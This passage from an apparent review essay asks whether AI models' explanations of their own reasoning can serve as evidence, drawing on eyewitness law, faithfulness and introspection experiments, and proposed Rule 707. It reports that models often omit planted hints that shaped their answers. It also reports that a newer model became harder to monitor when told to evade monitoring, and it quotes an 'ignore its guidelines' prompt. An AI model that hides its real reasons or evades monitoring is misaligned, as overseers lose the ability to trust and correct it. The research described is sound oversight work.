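Scores also varied by subject, averaging 43% across models for predictions about diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. An auditor who had tested a model only on medical records would therefore know little about how accurately it explains its ethical choices.

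Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. I agree with Mayne and colleagues that the difference is evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. But the replacements supplied about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what an observer learned from a model's account of itself could have come from an outsider who had seen only the case and the answer.

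The observers were also models, so the experiment does not show that people would have made better predictions. It is also unclear how high some of the scores could have gone, because a model that answers the same question differently on different days is hard to predict even from a perfect explanation. The researchers estimated that the highest possible score for Qwen3-32B was 78%, and they measured 36%.

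In one preliminary result, explanations tended to help observers more when the model had expressed more confidence in its answer. If later experiments confirm this, an auditor could tell a fact-finder when a model's confidence is informative, as researchers can now do for a witness's confidence in a first choice from a fair lineup.

### Changing the words but not the task

A model working on a long task may report how it is doing, for example that it is stuck or confident. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such reports follow the facts. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time, so none of the 200 runs could succeed. With every action, the model had to describe its state in a few words and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

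In some runs, the models could use a tool described as clearing internal buffers and returning the system to a neutral state. It only returned a message saying that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a 3, although its task was as hopeless as before.

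The models chose when to use the tool, so some ratings may have been at a peak and would have fallen anyway. But the models also chose when to use a second tool, which only checked the system's status, and their ratings fell much less after that. The soothing description produced the whole effect even without the soothing message. Szeider then told the models that such language was cosmetic and that they should report only on whether their submissions were succeeding. Ratings still fell in two of the four models.

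As Szeider accepts, the description may have changed something inside the models, and their reports may have accurately reflected the change. The reports would then be faithful but useless to anyone who wanted to know how the task was going. Similarly, Uriah Courtney's accuser may have described her growing confidence truthfully, but that confidence was a poor guide to who attacked her.

Szeider's result applies to a supervisor who relies on an AI system's progress reports. It does not apply directly to the hospital board's question, because Szeider did not ask the models why they had given an answer. The models also had to produce a rating each time, and might describe themselves differently unprompted.

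### Altering the model's internal state

Lindsey's experiments come closest to staging a theft to test witnesses, because Lindsey knew what he had put into the model. He obtained the internal pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording the model's activity when it was asked about dust and subtracting its average activity when it was asked about other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed something before it mentioned the word, and then identify the word correctly.

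Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best point in the network. When he injected nothing, none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. A "yes" from Opus 4.1 was therefore good evidence that a thought had been injected, but a "no" was only weak evidence that none had. In one trial where Lindsey had injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

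Even successful reports contained details that nobody could check. Opus 4.1 called one injected pattern "overly intense", which may be an embellishment. A fact-finder might reasonably accept that the model noticed the pattern and correctly identified its subject, but ignore its description of what noticing it was like.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles giving a witness information after the event. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the pattern for bread in the model's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted it as intentional. The model was evidently checking the word against its earlier internal state. This is a real form of self-knowledge, but Lindsey could make it produce a wrong answer by altering that state.

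Other researchers have since studied open models, whose workings they can examine more freely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that ordinary testing understates what models can detect. At one setting, Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injected concepts. The researchers then disabled the part of its internal activity that makes it refuse requests, on the theory that training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Detection rose to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The altered model both detected and correctly named the concept only 24.1% of the time. The researchers found that detecting and naming depend on largely separate mechanisms. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which used 821 concepts and two much larger open models, also found that a model may notice an anomaly but guess wrongly what it is.

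One objection is that the injection merely makes the model more likely to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The injection made it lean towards yes as much when asked whether humans can breathe underwater as when asked about injected thoughts. Lindsey found no such effect in a similar check on Opus 4.1, and the study of Gemma 3 27B also provides evidence against this explanation. The objection therefore holds for at least one small model but not, on present evidence, for the larger ones. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoided this problem by asking small models where in a text the injection had occurred, which can't be answered with a yes. The models scored below chance with random patterns of the same strength, which suggests that they were not just reacting to the size of the disturbance.

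A model that can notice "dust" may still not know why one patient ranked above another. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that injection puts a model in a situation that never occurs in ordinary use. A fact-finder cannot learn from these experiments how much access a model had to its own workings when it explained a particular decision.

Specialists may not need the model's report. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple detectors on models' internal activity to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Before the model began its trace, the detectors did as well as another model that read the whole trace, and they did better than that model once the trace was complete. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues translate a model's internal activity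 into words at each step of its trace to find where the trace differs from the computation. These methods need access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an ordinary user does not.

### Training models to explain themselves better

If a model's explanations are poor, its developer could train it to give better ones, but nobody has a supply of accurate explanations to train on. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) created a substitute. They removed the words of a sentence one at a time, found the word that most affected the model's answer, and trained the model to name it. For "I hate waking up early", which the model had classed as negative, the word was "hate".

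Doi and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if removing the word the model named changed the model's answer. For the larger of their two models, training raised the share of faithful explanations on one set of sentences from 14% to 25.5%. The model could also explain itself by rewriting a sentence to reverse its own answer, and training on such examples raised the rate for these explanations from 30% to 59.5%. Training in one style of explanation improved the others, and explanations also seemed to improve on tasks the models had not trained on. On one task, though, the larger model's rewritten sentences became less reliable. The researchers tested the models by editing words, the same method they had used to build the training examples, so the models may partly have learned to pass this kind of test. Both models were also small and already old at the time of the study.

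In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues rewarded models directly for disclosing what influenced their answers. In their example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and it might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the researchers add that Jordan stayed late "secretly", the model might instead answer that Jordan wanted to take credit. An explanation earned the reward if it mentioned an added word that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. The second condition prevents a model from scoring well by mentioning everything.

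Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between whether an addition changed a model's answer and whether the model mentioned it. A score of zero means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Training raised the scores of two models with 8 billion parameters from near zero to as high as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a set of questions from outside the training data. The skill carried over much less well to new kinds of influence than to new questions. After training on random words, one model became somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but training on opinions did not help it with random words. The other model showed no transfer either way.

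In the same experiment, models given a different kind of training learned to predict which additions would change their answers, but they still did not mention those additions when they explained themselves.

*Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes comparable progress with injected concepts. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to report them and could then name concepts that were not in its training, such as a volcano. None of this work involved the largest models. A developer who says that training has made a model's explanations faithful should be able to say which kinds of influence the training covered, since a model that has learned to disclose the influence of users' opinions may still fail to disclose the influence of a postcode.

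### Whether the tests suit the explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues think that most of these tests rest on assumptions that do not hold for language models. Many of the tests change a model's input and treat any change in the answer as a sign of what the model was relying on. But a model may answer the same question differently each time it is asked. It may also react to changes that mean nothing to a person, such as the removal of a comma. When a researcher deletes the words that the model named as important, the model may use general knowledge to give the same answer. Models have continued to classify the sentiment of a text after researchers removed every word that expressed sentiment. Unnatural edits can also cause a model to refuse the task, which reveals nothing about its original reasons.

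These objections count heavily against Doi and colleagues' test, which replaces words with a blank marker. They count less against Mayne and colleagues, who mostly used real cases and found, by running two of the models repeatedly, that most of the failure did not come from inconsistent answers. Lindsey's test does not edit the input at all. The objections are therefore a good reason to repeat runs and to measure a model's sensitivity to trivial changes, as Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend, but they do not make the results worthless.

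Herrewijnen and colleagues' larger proposal is to judge explanations by whether people can act on them. A doctor could assess a model's explanation as an argument for a diagnosis, without assuming that it describes how the model reached the diagnosis. This helps a doctor who wants to know whether the diagnosis is right, but not a board that wants to know whether the system used a patient's postcode to reach it. Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal does not remove the need to measure faithfulness.

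### Why the results disagree and how long they last

The designs disagree mainly because they measure different things. The hospital board's system might rank patients mostly by blood pressure, give a slight advantage to patients from one postcode, and always give blood pressure as its reason. An observer who believed that explanation would predict most other rankings correctly, so the system would do well on Mayne and colleagues' test. A researcher who changed the postcode, saw the ranking change and found no mention of the postcode in the explanation would mark the same system as unfaithful. Both results would be correct, and the board would need the first to plan its work and the second to answer a complaint of discrimination.

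Sun (2026) concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single measure is enough for every task. An auditor should therefore choose the test that fits the fact-finder's question. Eyewitness experts face a similar problem, since a jury can learn little about childhood memories from research on lineups.

The results also go out of date much faster than research on human memory. A psychologist can still cite a good experiment from the 1980s, because witnesses have not changed. Chen and colleagues' best-known figures describe two models from early 2025, and Lindsey's experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newest models in Mayne and colleagues' study included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but by September 2026 OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra.

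The published evidence on GPT-6 Astra concerns monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's trace. Guan, Wang and colleagues had warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that it might be fragile as developers changed their training methods and built larger systems. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. OpenAI says that the finding comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. The finding does not measure how often Astra misdescribes its reasons in ordinary use, but it shows that a newer model can be harder to monitor, so an auditor cannot assume that this year's model will disclose its reasons at least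 as often as last year's did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

The table gives the main result and the most important limit of each design.

| Design | Finding | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint and look for it in the explanation | Models disclosed 25–39% of influential hints in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 40–90% in Young's | Rates depend on the hint and on who marks the traces; an omission need not make the rest false |
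| Use the explanation to predict the model's other answers | Explanations corrected 11–37% of wrong predictions, according to Mayne and colleagues | An average can hide a rare but serious omission; the observers were models |
| Change the wording while the task stays the same | Ratings of strain fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale after a useless "reset", as Szeider found | Tests reports of a state, not reasons for an answer |
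| Alter the internal state and ask about it | Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named about 20% of injected concepts under the best conditions, with no false alarms, as Lindsey found | Artificial setting; noticing a concept is much simpler than explaining a decision |

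## Deciding whether to exclude a self-explanation or discount it

Even with good test results from an auditor, the hospital board has to decide what to do with the system's account of why it ranked one patient first. The board could exclude the account or give it limited weight. To exclude it, someone would have to remove it before board members read it, just as a judge keeps excluded evidence from the jury. People cannot easily ignore a persuasive reason once they have seen it.

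### Three conditions for admitting a model's report

The fullest case for exclusion is *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026), which concerns models' statements about whether they are conscious. Šekrst borrows the word "admissibility" from the courtroom because people enter such statements into records, including welfare assessments and the documents that developers publish about their models. Of the works discussed here, the paper comes closest to comparing a model with a witness, although it draws its theory from the philosophy of testimony and not from cases about eyewitnesses.

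Šekrst illustrates the theory with the weather. If someone tells you that it is raining, you have a reason to believe it, because the rain is part of why she spoke. A recording of the same sentence tells you nothing about today's weather. By the same reasoning, a model's statement about itself is evidence only if it is about that model and if the state it reports helped to produce it. Šekrst turns this into three conditions, and a report must meet all of them:

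1. Frame invariance: the content of the report stays the same when someone puts the same question differently, even in words that presuppose the opposite answer.
2. Self-specificity: the "I" in the report refers to the system that produced it, however the questioner frames the question.
3. Provenance: either the report's wording was merely available in the training text, and no stage of training that selected texts for the purpose made it the model's default reply, or the report demonstrably depends on an internal state of the system. To show such dependence, researchers must identify the state by something other than its tendency to produce such reports, and changing the state while the prompt stays the same must change the report.

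The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a report could meet all three and still be false.

Šekrst tested small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo 2, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their developers have published copies saved during training, so Šekrst could look for when the models begin to talk about themselves as AI. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, that Pythia learned from. It occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a text collection that closely resembles OLMo 2's first training text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the much smaller set of example conversations later used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant.

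The finished assistant's answers depended heavily on the question. Šekrst asked it each question 25 times. Asked plainly whether it was conscious, it said no 23 times. When told to answer in one word without hedging, it said no 15 times and yes nine times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human's day in 24 of the 25 entries, with walks by a river and jogs through a park.

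A larger set of questions tested the first condition more strictly. The assistant denied having an inner life in 59% of its answers to direct questions, but in 92% when the prompt began by telling it that it had none. Šekrst also removed the hidden markers that show the model whose turn it is to speak. Without them, the model claimed an inner life in response to 32% of direct questions, up from 8%.

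Every kind of report in the study failed at least one condition. Šekrst therefore rejects the models' denials of consciousness as well as their claims to it, since training produced both. Šekrst concludes that the models have not met the standard, which leaves open whether some internal state also contributes to what they say.

Šekrst argues that discounting a trained denial would not be enough. On this view, readers take the denial for a first-person report because it has the form of one, and they change their beliefs in a direction it cannot support. Šekrst calls this "a ground for exclusion rather than for discounting". A judge may similarly exclude evidence that is likely to mislead jurors more than it informs them. The argument assumes that readers cannot correct for what they know about the source. The experiments on AI explanations give it some support, since Palod and colleagues'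 participants accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever explanation they saw. But nobody had told those participants how often the explanations failed.

### Applying the conditions to accounts of reasoning

Šekrst's data are about consciousness, so applying the conditions to a model's reasons for an answer is an inference. Frame invariance is the easiest condition to apply. The hospital board could ask the system why it ranked the patient first, then ask again in words that assume her age was the reason. If the system cites blood pressure the first time and age the second, the board has good grounds to distrust both accounts. A consistent answer would prove much less, because the system might cite blood pressure every time and still be using her postcode.

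Requiring self-specificity would exclude some explanations that people read every day. Users often see a summary of a reasoning trace, and if a second model wrote the summary, it is not the first model's account of itself. The one-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment would fail for this reason.

Provenance is the hardest condition to transfer to accounts of reasoning. Developers train assistants to give tidy reasons, but they do not supply "I ranked her first because of her blood pressure" as a stock reply the way OLMo 2's example conversations supplied "as an AI language model", so it is unclear whether such an explanation has a suitable origin. To show that an explanation depends on an internal state, researchers would have to change something inside the model while leaving the prompt alone, but most tests instead plant a hint in the prompt. Read literally, the condition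 could therefore exclude the explanations of a model that had disclosed every planted hint. It makes more sense to ask whether the explanation changes when the cause of the answer changes, whether that cause is in the prompt or inside the model.

People would often fail this standard too. Šekrst cites 1977 research by Nisbett and Wilson, which found that people confidently explain their own behaviour even when they cannot have known what caused it. Šekrst argues that this supports the standard, because we already distrust such explanations. But courts normally let witnesses give them. If the girl in Uriah Courtney's case had explained why she chose photograph number 4, the jury could have heard her reasons and given them little weight.

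The choice between excluding and discounting a model's self-report also depends on whether anyone can measure how often such reports are wrong. Researchers can plant hints and count how often a model falsely denies following them, but nobody can find out how often its denials of consciousness are wrong, so nobody can say how far to discount them. Lindsey's injected concepts come closest to providing the same kind of check on reports of internal states, and Šekrst accepts them as a genuine, though unreliable, example of the dependence that the third condition requires.

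### Against dismissing a whole class of statements

In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) objects to people switching between trusting and ignoring chatbots. We argue with chatbots about history and law, accept their corrections and hold inconsistencies against them. Philosophers call a speaker treated this way an informant, as opposed to a mere source of information such as a thermometer, which we check for accuracy but not for sincerity. Yet when a chatbot says that it finds a problem interesting, many people dismiss the statement without considering any evidence about it. Petruzella regards this as prejudgement, because they reject the statement based on what kind of speaker made it and what it is about.

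People who reject a model's self-reports usually argue that models learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Petruzella replies that models also learned about the Battle of Hastings from human writing. A better argument is that historians examined evidence and wrote the books that models learned from, while no similar route connects a model's inner states to what it says about them. Petruzella accepts that this difference is real and may justify treating the two kinds of statement somewhat differently. But we trust models about history mainly because we can check their answers, and hardly anyone has traced how a model came to know a particular date. People who reject self-reports should therefore say what check would satisfy them.

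That challenge is stronger against casual dismissal than against Šekrst, who states in advance what would make a report admissible. Petruzella and Šekrst also agree that denials deserve no special trust. Petruzella points to patients with depersonalisation disorder, who may sincerely say they feel like automatons although they plainly still have experiences.

Šekrst and Petruzella disagree about what to do until better evidence arrives. Šekrst would keep a model's report out of the record until someone had shown that it depends on the state it describes. Petruzella would consider the report alongside evidence from the model's behaviour, structure and internal activity, and express the result as a probability. That assessment would start again whenever a developer changed the model significantly.

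Petruzella's approach suits accounts of reasoning better. Petruzella mainly argues against dismissing reports of feelings and experiences, but notes that people already take more practical self-reports seriously, such as a model's statement that it is uncertain. Researchers measure how accurate those statements are and try to improve them. They can do the same for a model's statement about whether a hint influenced its answer, so a fact-finder who rejected that statement merely because a model made it would lose evidence whose accuracy could have been tested.

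However, Petruzella's proposal to give affirmations and denials of inner states equal weight initially does not transfer to self-explanations. Once researchers have measured how often a model admits following hints, an admission and a denial may deserve very different weights.

### Machine evidence and proposed Rule 707

Under American evidence law, if an expert witness relies on an AI system, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable. But according to the abstract of an article by Jeffrey Bellin, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

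A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). It then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

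Some of the most influential comments came from Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who wrote the 2017 article "Machine Testimony". Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Roth suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", which would describe the relevant evidence more precisely. Critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to use AI evidence without a human expert, but Roth answered that the existing rules already allow this.

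In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but decided not to send it forward. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). It keeps Rule 702's requirements, and to meet them, an expert would ordinarily have to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

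Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to consult technology experts in the autumn, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin's abstract states that the proposal did not survive public comment, whereas Furman describes a draft the committee was still studying.

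The draft would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. The hospital system's ranking might qualify, but it is less clear that the system's account of its own reasons would. Even so, the committee's explanatory note suggests how a judge might treat that account. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find the method unproven. The party offering the evidence may overcome this by having an expert explain how the developer trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. A fluent explanation from the system itself would not establish how the developer trained it or that it rarely makes mistakes.

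Bellin would instead extend the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Bellin thinks the rule's many exceptions would separate the AI statements worth admitting from the rest. The committee had doubted that the rule applies, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A lawyer could question a chatbot further, but its answers would have the problem that Judge Barkett saw with eyewitnesses, who often do not know what influenced them.

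Under the draft, a judge would decide whether the system was reliable enough, and the jury would then weigh its output. A fact-finder could treat self-explanations similarly, although the committee wrote its draft for another purpose. The fact-finder would consider an explanation only if someone had measured, on similar tasks, how often the model's explanations mention a real influence and how often they cite one that had no effect. Without at least a rough figure for each, nobody can tell how much weight to give the explanation, so it is safer to exclude it.

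### What an admission or a denial is worth

An example with invented figures shows how the two rates work. An investigator wants to know whether a model followed a hint planted in a question. Before reading the model's explanation, she puts the probability that it did at 30%. If the model followed the hint, its explanation contains an admission 40% of the time. If it didn't, the explanation contains a false admission 5% of the time. Any explanation without an admission counts as a denial, even if it never mentions the hint.

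In 1,000 such cases, the model would follow the hint 300 times. It would admit this in 120 of those cases (40%) and deny it in 180. In the other 700 cases, it would falsely admit following the hint 35 times and correctly deny it 665 times.

| | Admits following the hint | Denies it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the hint | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Did not follow it | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 155 | 845 | 1,000 |

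If the model admits following the hint, the investigator's case is one of the 155 in the first column. The admission is true in 120 of them, so the probability that the model followed the hint rises from 30% to 120 ÷ 155, or about 77%. If the model denies it, her case is one of the other 845. The model followed the hint in 180 of those, so the probability falls only to 180 ÷ 845, or about 21%.

Likelihood ratios give the same result. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a statement is if the claim is true than if it is false, so a ratio of 1 means the statement carries no information. For an admission, the ratio is 40% ÷ 5% = 8. For a denial, the claim is that the model did not follow the hint, and the ratio is 95% ÷ 60%, or about 1.6.

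To use a ratio, the investigator multiplies it by the odds she started with. A 30% probability that the model followed the hint means odds of 3:7. An admission multiplies those odds by 8, which makes them 24:7, or 77%. A denial raises the odds that the model did not follow the hint from 7:3 to about 11:3, which leaves a 21% chance that it did.

The denial is weak evidence because this model usually denies following a hint whether or not it did. Even if it never made a false admission, the ratio for a denial would be only 100% ÷ 60%, or about 1.7. An admission is stronger evidence because false admissions are rare. If the model made them 15% of the time instead of 5%, an admission would raise the probability to only 53%, while a denial would still lower it to about 23%. The investigator therefore needs the disclosure rate mainly to judge denials, and the false-admission rate mainly to judge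 admissions. Lindsey's experiment with injected concepts had a similar imbalance.

A denial can be more informative than an admission. Suppose a developer trained a model to disclose influences so eagerly that it admitted to 95% of the hints it followed and 60% of those it did not follow. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.6 for an admission and 8 for a denial. Cheah and colleagues designed their reward to prevent this.

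The investigator can replace the invented disclosure rate with a measured one. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answers. At that rate, it would disclose the hint in 75 of 300 such cases and omit it in 225. With the other two figures unchanged, an admission would raise the probability that the hint changed the answer from 30% to 75 ÷ 110, or 68%. An explanation that did not mention the hint would lower it only to 225 ÷ 890, or 25%, so that explanation would hardly be worth considering.

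Measurements of the same model can differ enough to change an investigator's decision. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 39% of influential hints in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 74.8% in Young's. If its explanation doesn't mention a hint, the probability that the hint influenced the answer falls from 30% to 22% using the lower rate, or to 10% using the higher one. An investigator who looked further whenever the probability exceeded 15% would therefore do so using Chen's rate but not Young's. She would need an auditor to tell her which experiment was more like her own case.

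Neither experiment gives the false-admission rate, because both disclosure rates cover only cases in which the hint had changed the answer. The 5% is therefore still invented, and the published disclosure rates cannot establish how much weight an admission deserves. Young's figures do help with the starting probability, because the models switched to the hinted option in about 29% of the runs with a hint, close to the invented 30%.

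An investigator cannot tell how often a model's denials are true by studying a single denial. The sentence "I did not use the hint" reads the same whether it is true or false. A detailed or confident denial should count for more only if someone has found that such denials are true more often. An auditor who has tested the model on many planted hints can report how often its denials are true, much as an expert on memory can report how often witnesses are right.

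### Adding other evidence

Corroborating evidence adds another likelihood ratio to the calculation. Suppose that the model denies following the hint, so the investigator removes the hint and runs the question again, and the answer changes. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that the answer would change 90% of the time if the model had followed the hint and 10% of the time if it had not, because answers sometimes vary between runs. The ratio is 9, so the odds that the model followed the hint rise from 180 to 665 after the denial to 1,620 to 665, or about 71%. If the answer had stayed the same, the probability would have fallen to about 3%. Either result is much stronger evidence than the denial.

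The changed answer alone would have raised the probability from 30% to 79%, and the denial lowers it to 71%. If the investigator would act the same at either figure, she does not need an auditor to determine exactly how much weight the denial deserves. To that extent, New York's former rule that corroboration makes an expert unnecessary was sensible. But the rerun does not change the denial's likelihood ratio, and the investigator needs at least a rough idea of that ratio to know that she can ignore the denial.

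She can multiply ratios this way only if the pieces of evidence do not share a source of error. Asking the model a second time usually adds little. If she treated two denials as independent, she would lower the probability from 30% to about 15%. But if the model's training makes it repeat the same denial every time, the second one adds nothing and the probability should stay at 21%. Agreement between a reasoning trace and the final explanation calls for similar caution, because the same model wrote both. The two eyewitnesses in Courtney's case also agreed, but they chose from photographs with the same flaws, so the second identification deserved less weight than an independent one.

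## Checking that expert guidance improves judgement

An auditor who has measured how often a model admits following a hint, and how often it does so falsely, can tell a fact-finder how much weight to give an admission or a denial. The fact-finder may still misuse the figures. Judges have long worried that jurors may believe whatever an expert tells them and, separately, that jurors who hear about the failings of memory may stop believing witnesses at all.

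### The fear that jurors defer to experts

The Eleventh Circuit expressed the first worry in *United States v. Frazier* (2004). A woman said that Frazier had raped her, but investigators found none of his hair or semen. Robert Tressel, a forensic investigator, wanted to tell the jury that such traces "would be expected" if her account were true. The trial judge excluded the opinion because Tressel could not say how often investigators find them. The appeal court agreed, warning that expert testimony may have "talismanic significance" for jurors. It also repeated a remark from *Daubert* that expert evidence can be "both powerful and quite misleading" because it is hard to evaluate.

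Tressel's "expected" could have meant anything from slightly more likely than not to almost certain. Two FBI examiners later gave the jury figures. One had found transferred hair in only 2–5% of her rape cases, while the other had found semen in 75–80% of his sexual assault cases. Tressel had mentioned both traces in the same sentence, and jurors who trusted him would not have known that one was rare and the other common. An auditor who called a model's explanations "generally faithful" would likewise be asking readers to trust the auditor's judgement without telling them how often the explanations were faithful.

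The court was right to distrust a vague opinion, but it cited *Daubert* rather than experiments to support its view of jurors. If jurors defer to experts, they should follow a mistaken expert as readily as a sound one. In *Helping jurors to evaluate eyewitness identifications*, Martire gave some mock jurors accurate expert testimony and others erroneous testimony. Neither kind of testimony measurably changed how well the jurors told accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making* reports that, in research on rape trials, jurors who heard an expert kept using their own judgement.

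*Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking* (Penrod and Cutler, 1989) describes an experiment in which an expert estimated the probability that an eyewitness was right. Explaining the estimate increased its influence on mock jurors if the expert had relied on interviews with the witness, but made no difference if the expert had relied on research. Jurors therefore seem to defer less than the court feared, at least to an expert hired by one side.

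### Sensitivity and scepticism

The other worry is that expert testimony may produce scepticism, a general fall in belief, rather than sensitivity, a better ability to tell accurate identifications from mistaken ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that jurors who hear no expert believe 80% of accurate identifications and 60% of mistaken ones. If an expert's testimony lowers these figures to 60% and 40%, it has produced scepticism. If it lowers only the second figure, to 40%, it has produced sensitivity. The table applies the figures to 100 accurate identifications and 100 mistaken ones.

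| | Accurate ones believed | Mistaken ones believed | Correct judgements out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | 80 | 60 | 120 |
| Scepticism | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 80 | 40 | 140 |

Sceptical jurors are right no more often than before, because they wrongly believe 20 fewer witnesses but wrongly disbelieve 20 more. In a criminal court, that may be a good exchange for anyone who would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person. But if most identifications are accurate, scepticism reduces the number of correct judgements. With 160 accurate identifications and 40 mistaken ones, that number would fall from 144 to 120. A hospital board could also become more sceptical without an auditor, by deciding to distrust every explanation it reads.

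Expert testimony could help jurors recognise weak identifications, or it could make them doubt any witness. To tell these effects apart, researchers must vary the quality of the identification as well as whether an expert testifies. Several early experiments varied only whether an expert testified, so either effect might have explained the fall in convictions they found.

Sensitivity is also harder to detect than scepticism. By a standard statistical calculation, an experiment in which each juror judged one witness would need about 170 jurors to have a good chance of detecting the scepticism in the table, but about 630 to detect the sensitivity. Most of the experiments below had fewer than 630 participants, so those that found no gain in sensitivity may have missed one.

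### Experts in scripted trials

Cutler, Penrod and Dexter designed a 1989 experiment to separate the two effects. As Penrod and Cutler report, 538 students each watched one of 20 versions of a videotaped robbery trial. In some versions, the robber wore a disguise and showed a weapon, the witness viewed the lineup two weeks later, and the police gave suggestive instructions. In the others, the robber wore no disguise and hid the weapon, the witness viewed the lineup after two days, and the police gave neutral instructions. The witness said she was either 80% or 100% confident. In most versions, a psychologist testified for the defence, and the prosecutor cross-examined him about his fee, his record of testifying only for defendants and the limits of the research.

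The researchers measured effects using d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Penrod and Cutler treat 0.3 as noteworthy. Without an expert, the quality of the identification conditions had little effect on verdicts (d = 0.20). When the expert explained the research in words, it had a large effect (d = 0.94). Expert testimony also reduced the influence of the witness's confidence on how credible she seemed, from 0.52 to 0.11. It did not make the students more sceptical overall.

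The students who heard no expert already knew that disguises, delays and suggestive instructions lead to mistakes, but they made little use of this knowledge when they judged the witness. An expert can therefore help jurors with a subject they already understand, which weakens the reasoning of courts that exclude experts because the subject is common knowledge.

Extra detail made the testimony less useful. When the expert added error rates from experiments and described effects as small, medium or large, the influence of the conditions on verdicts fell to 0.08. When he also rated how likely this identification was to be correct, the influence was 0.24. The explanation in words also had a drawback. Students who heard it convicted less often when the witness was 100% confident than when she was 80% confident, apparently because they had learned to count confidence against her.

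The expert in this experiment discussed how the crime and the lineup might have affected the witness in the case. MacLin avoided doing that in *Kepner*. The experiment's good result therefore supports testimony about the facts of a case more directly than it supports the general testimony that the Iowa court admitted. The court left undecided whether experts may testify about the facts of a case.

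Cutler, Dexter and Penrod (1989), in *Expert Testimony and Jury Decision Making*, compared students with people who had served on juries and found few differences. Expert testimony improved both groups' sensitivity without making them more sceptical.

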